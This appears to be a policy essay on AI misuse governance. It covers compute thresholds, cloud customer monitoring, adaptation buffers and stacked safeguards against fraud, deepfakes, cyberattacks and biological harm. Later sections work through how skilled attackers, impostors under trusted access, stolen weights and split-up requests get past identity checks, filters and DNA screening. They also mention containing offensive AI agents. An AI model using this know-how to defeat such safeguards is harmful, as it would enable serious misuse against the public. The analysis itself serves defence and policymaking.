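Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research arm, wrote the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her warning that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turns her paper into advice for policymakers. It argues that thresholds assume that compute indicates capability and that capability indicates risk, and that neither assumption is reliable.

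Cohere disputes the link between compute and capability, pointing out that cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and new designs all improve a model without a matching increase in compute. It cites Falcon, a model with 180 billion parameters that did worse than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. This comparison is weaker than it looks because compute depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, the smaller model would use as much compute as Falcon if its developer trained it on 22.5 times as much text. Llama 3 is also newer. The example shows that size is a bad guide to capability and that methods improve. But a first filter only requires compute to be a useful guide to models built in the same year with similar methods, and the example doesn't rule that out.

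The stronger objection is that a model's capability is an unreliable guide to its risk. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and users, so no measure of training compute could distinguish them. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) gives the military example of Ukrainian forces using models with only millions of parameters, at scale and on modest hardware. It concludes that governments should judge systems by what they have been shown to do and the conditions of their use. A soldier's use of a drone isn't misuse as defined here, but the same reasoning applies to an undressing app.

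It is less clear what should replace thresholds. Cohere suggests other or additional ways to choose models, thresholds that change over time, and better rules for counting operations. Most of these changes would reform thresholds rather than abolish them, and Heim and Koessler could accept many of them.

The main disagreement is over how much it costs to choose which models to test without using compute. Suppose developers release 2,000 models in a year and a thorough test costs $1 million. Testing them all would cost $2 billion. Testing only the 20 models above a compute threshold would cost $20 million, but would miss any dangerous models among the other 1,980. Giving each of those a quick $1,000 test would add only about $2 million. If the quick test works, the regulator keeps nearly all the savings and also screens small models, though it would still need another trigger for testing narrow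 biological models.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raises a further difficulty. If legislators leave a threshold unchanged, it covers more and more small companies as computing gets cheaper. If they raise it, it misses small models that now have the abilities it was meant to catch. This is a problem for a law that tracks one fixed ability, but a threshold meant to identify the leading models can be raised as those models use more compute.

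### Preparing for capabilities to spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner separates two aims that debates about compute often mix. Governments can track how fast the most advanced AI is progressing by watching the largest training runs. Guarding against one particular ability, such as helping a novice to hack the power grid, is harder because the cost of reproducing that ability keeps falling after somebody first achieves it.

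Toner compares the falling amount of compute needed for a given AI ability to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restriction would become more invasive and less effective. Toner proposes instead using the period before an ability spreads to make its misuse less harmful.

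Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reach a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They favour resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. Their best precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with odd inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them, yet they became mainly a defensive tool. Defenders had the advantage of deeper access to their own systems. A small hospital with no security staff has the same access but nobody to use it. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk.

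Some of these safeguards need no advanced technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts the options into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrates them with phishing emails tailored to a company's staff. To help avoid an attack, the company can make employees' contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff and requiring a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. As a remedy, it can keep some false documents among the real ones to limit the damage from a theft. These measures work against emails written by any model or by a person.

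Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to build AI agents that attack, because automation changes the economics of hacking. If an automated attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 brings in $5,000, an attacker makes $4,000 from every 1,000 targets. With $500 of human labour per target, the same campaign would lose $495,000. Cheap agents therefore make it worth attacking the many small, badly maintained systems that hackers used to ignore, and there aren't enough human defenders to check them all. Zhuo and colleagues would train attacking agents on isolated copies of real systems, turn the records of successful attacks into patches and tests, and release only agents that defend.

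The plan depends on containing the attacking agents, which nobody can take for granted after the Hugging Face intrusion. Zhuo and colleagues also respond to the view that criminals will make little use of unreliable agents, arguing that early phishing kits were unreliable too but were still profitable.

Resilience has limits that better planning won't remove. Puri notes that it may be much easier to design and release a pathogen with AI than to develop a vaccine and get it to a whole population. Adaptation also does little for someone whose classmates have already seen a fake nude of them. Resilience also requires coordinating many agencies, budgets and private companies, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies with one order. Kapoor and Narayanan think this explains why governments have neglected resilience. They are right that governments should get better at ordinary policymaking,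 but that isn't very reassuring.

Toner approves of some restrictions, such as delaying the public release of open versions of the most advanced models. Even with this approach, somebody has to monitor those models, because nobody can prepare for an ability without knowing it is coming.

### What cloud providers can see

Compute monitoring can also cover the computation used to run models, which matters more for small ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) examines improvements from outside the model, including longer computation, added tools and restricted material such as classified data. In one case it cites, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's o3-mini at its high setting by using a new way of combining many attempts. A company that rents out the chips might notice the extra computation.

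Such a company could start by finding out who its customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared this with checks that other industries already make. Cloud companies would also report foreign customers' transactions that could result in the training of large AI models, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024). The rule was still a proposal in the copy that AGORA collected in March 2025, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

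The reporting duty would do nothing about a customer who runs a small model or spends 70 cents fine-tuning one. Hyperdimensional adds that a size limit on such duties would show evaders exactly how to split up their work. The identity check is more useful here because it could lead investigators to a foreign customer after an attack, whatever the size of the model. But the proposal would not cover American customers or anyone with a suitable computer at home.

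Providers could also look for misuse by monitoring how much computation each customer uses. This might detect attackers who search large amounts of code for flaws, since that benefits from a great deal of computation, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that an attacker would stand out from other heavy users. It has almost no chance of detecting disinformation campaigns. The largest version of Puri's Brexit-style campaign takes 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which one rented chip running at 4 × 10^14 operations a second could complete in 25 minutes for less than a dollar. At a tenth of that speed, the job would take about four hours and cost about $8.

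Reading what customers send to a model reveals more than monitoring their compute use, but it is also more intrusive. Goemans and colleagues suggest that an automated check could keep records only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as work on a pathogen. A provider might then investigate a customer whose content is flagged and whose compute use suddenly rises, unless the customer is verified and has a legitimate reason. Customers who rent bare hardware and run their own model are much harder to check. Checking them might require advances in confidential computing, which keeps data hidden even from the owner of the machine. Goemans and colleagues say that nobody has studied the commercial, technical and legal feasibility of cloud monitoring in depth.

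*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a more optimistic view of the technology. Commercial products already exist for 15 of 20 ways to govern models at the time of use, including account identification, output filters and limits on how fast a customer can send requests. Some cloud companies add their own checks to other companies' models. Google's cloud, for example, screens images sent to Claude for suspected child abuse material, separately from Anthropic's filters.

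Ansari judges 13 of the 20 methods adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped user, three against a state, and none against a state that runs the model itself. These are mostly one person's judgements, though a second rater checked seven of the 20 readiness scores and agreed exactly on five.

Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than technology. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and considers it unsettled whether existing privacy law would allow enough monitoring to be effective. Requests to a chatbot can reveal a person's illness or affair, whereas a training run reveals a company's plans. Monitoring use still appeals to regulators because many countries host no frontier training and can govern only how models are used.

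### The months before a capability spreads

Toner's "adaptation buffer," which Heim and Pilz call the critical period, is the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that it lasts a few months at most, slightly less than the UK's AI Security Institute estimated for offensive cyber skills.

Whether that is enough depends on how long defenders take. The period of exposure is roughly

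preparation time − (forecast lead + months until spread).

Suppose hospitals need 12 months to replace vulnerable software, and open-weight models gain a new hacking ability six months after it first appears. The hospitals are exposed for six months. If evaluators predict the ability three months before it appears, and developers delay open versions by two months, the exposure falls to one month. For this reason, Toner recommends working on both forecasts and delays.

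Toner suggests protecting against cyberattacks by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best new models into widely used defensive software, and planning how to recover from a large attack. Toner's suggestions for biology include screening DNA orders, developing vaccines that work against many strains, stockpiling protective equipment, and detecting outbreaks sooner. Toner claims no expertise in either field and offers the lists as a sketch. Several of these measures would take years, which is a good reason to start before any model makes them urgent.

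Compute monitoring helps identify which models to test first. This provides early warning only if someone runs the tests and the results are shared outside the company. Monitoring may never give warning of a biological model, whose training run can be 1,000 times too small to be flagged. For sexual deepfakes, the time to prepare ran out when DeepNude appeared in 2019.

### How much overlapping safeguards let through

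Several imperfect safeguards can add up to a strong one. Suppose people make 1,000 attempts to get help from a hosted model with a dangerous piece of DNA. An identity check lets through 20% of attempts, a filter 30% and the DNA company's screening 50%. If the three are independent, the share that passes all of them is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or 30 attempts. If the developer then publishes the weights, the identity check and the filter no longer apply, and 500 attempts get through.

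The remaining safeguard, screening, also becomes more valuable once the weights are public. If better screening halves its failure rate to 25%, it stops 15 more attempts while the model is hosted and 250 more once the weights are public. Compute monitoring, which isn't one of the three safeguards, affects the result indirectly by helping a regulator decide which developers must have an identity check and a filter.

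The 3% figure is probably too optimistic, because the same skilled people tend to get past every safeguard. In the table below, each safeguard has the same overall failure rate as before, but 200 of the attempts come from skilled attackers.

| Share that passes | 200 skilled attempts | 800 other attempts | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| Filter | 90% | 15% | 30% |
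| DNA screening | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| All three | 65% (130 attempts) | 0.3% (2 attempts) | 13% (132 attempts) |

More than four times as many attempts now succeed, and skilled people make nearly all of the successful ones. A regulator who tested each safeguard separately would get the same results in both cases.

Safeguards can also weaken one another directly. Trusted access programmes relax some filters for approved users, so an impostor who passes the identity check meets a weaker filter. Zhuo and colleagues observe that developers' safeguards all rest on assumptions about what attackers have and can do. Someone who steals the model's weights bypasses both the identity check and the filter. DNA screening is more independent, because a different company runs it on different information. But a respected laboratory's name might help a dishonest employee get past both the model provider and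 the DNA company.

The success rate could also be below 3%, if DNA screening happened to catch exactly the people whom the filter missed. Developers and DNA companies could check this by having the same group of testers try to get past all the safeguards in sequence.

### Four harms, hosted and open

The balance between compute monitoring and other safeguards depends on the type of harm and how users access the model. The table gives a judgement for each case, based on the evidence for each individual safeguard.

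| Harm and type of model | Does compute monitoring help? | Safeguard that does most | What remains uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, hosted | Very little | Investigating accounts and banning them | Messages that look legitimate, and scammers who change provider |
| Fraud, open-weight | No | Staff training and a second approval for payments | People at home, with no colleague to ask |
| Sexual imagery, hosted | No | Filters on requests and images, with a legal duty to have them | Sites whose owners ignore the law |
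| Sexual imagery, open-weight | No | Pressure on app stores, hosts and payment firms | Private copies on home computers |
| Cyberattack, hosted | Yes, it picks out models to test | Trusted access combined with filters | Stolen accounts, and attacks split into harmless-looking requests |
| Cyberattack, open-weight | Some, as early warning | Fixing software before the ability spreads | Old systems that nobody maintains |
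| Biological harm, hosted | Yes for general models, little for biological ones | Trusted access combined with filters | Qualified people who hide their purpose |
| Biological harm, open-weight | Some warning from general models | Screening of DNA orders | Companies that don't screen |

Compute monitoring helps most when a new ability still needs a very large model and defenders can make use of the warning. Cyberattacks fit that description best. Fraud and sexual imagery don't fit it, so a government could drop compute monitoring for those harms without losing much protection. It couldn't do the same for cyberattacks or biological misuse unless it had another way to decide which models to test before release.

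A hosted model can also move to the open-weight row if its weights leak or its developer publishes them. Only the safeguards in that row then remain, and some of them take years to build. A developer or regulator deciding whether a strong model's weights should become public therefore needs to know both how the model scored and how ready the DNA companies and software maintainers are.
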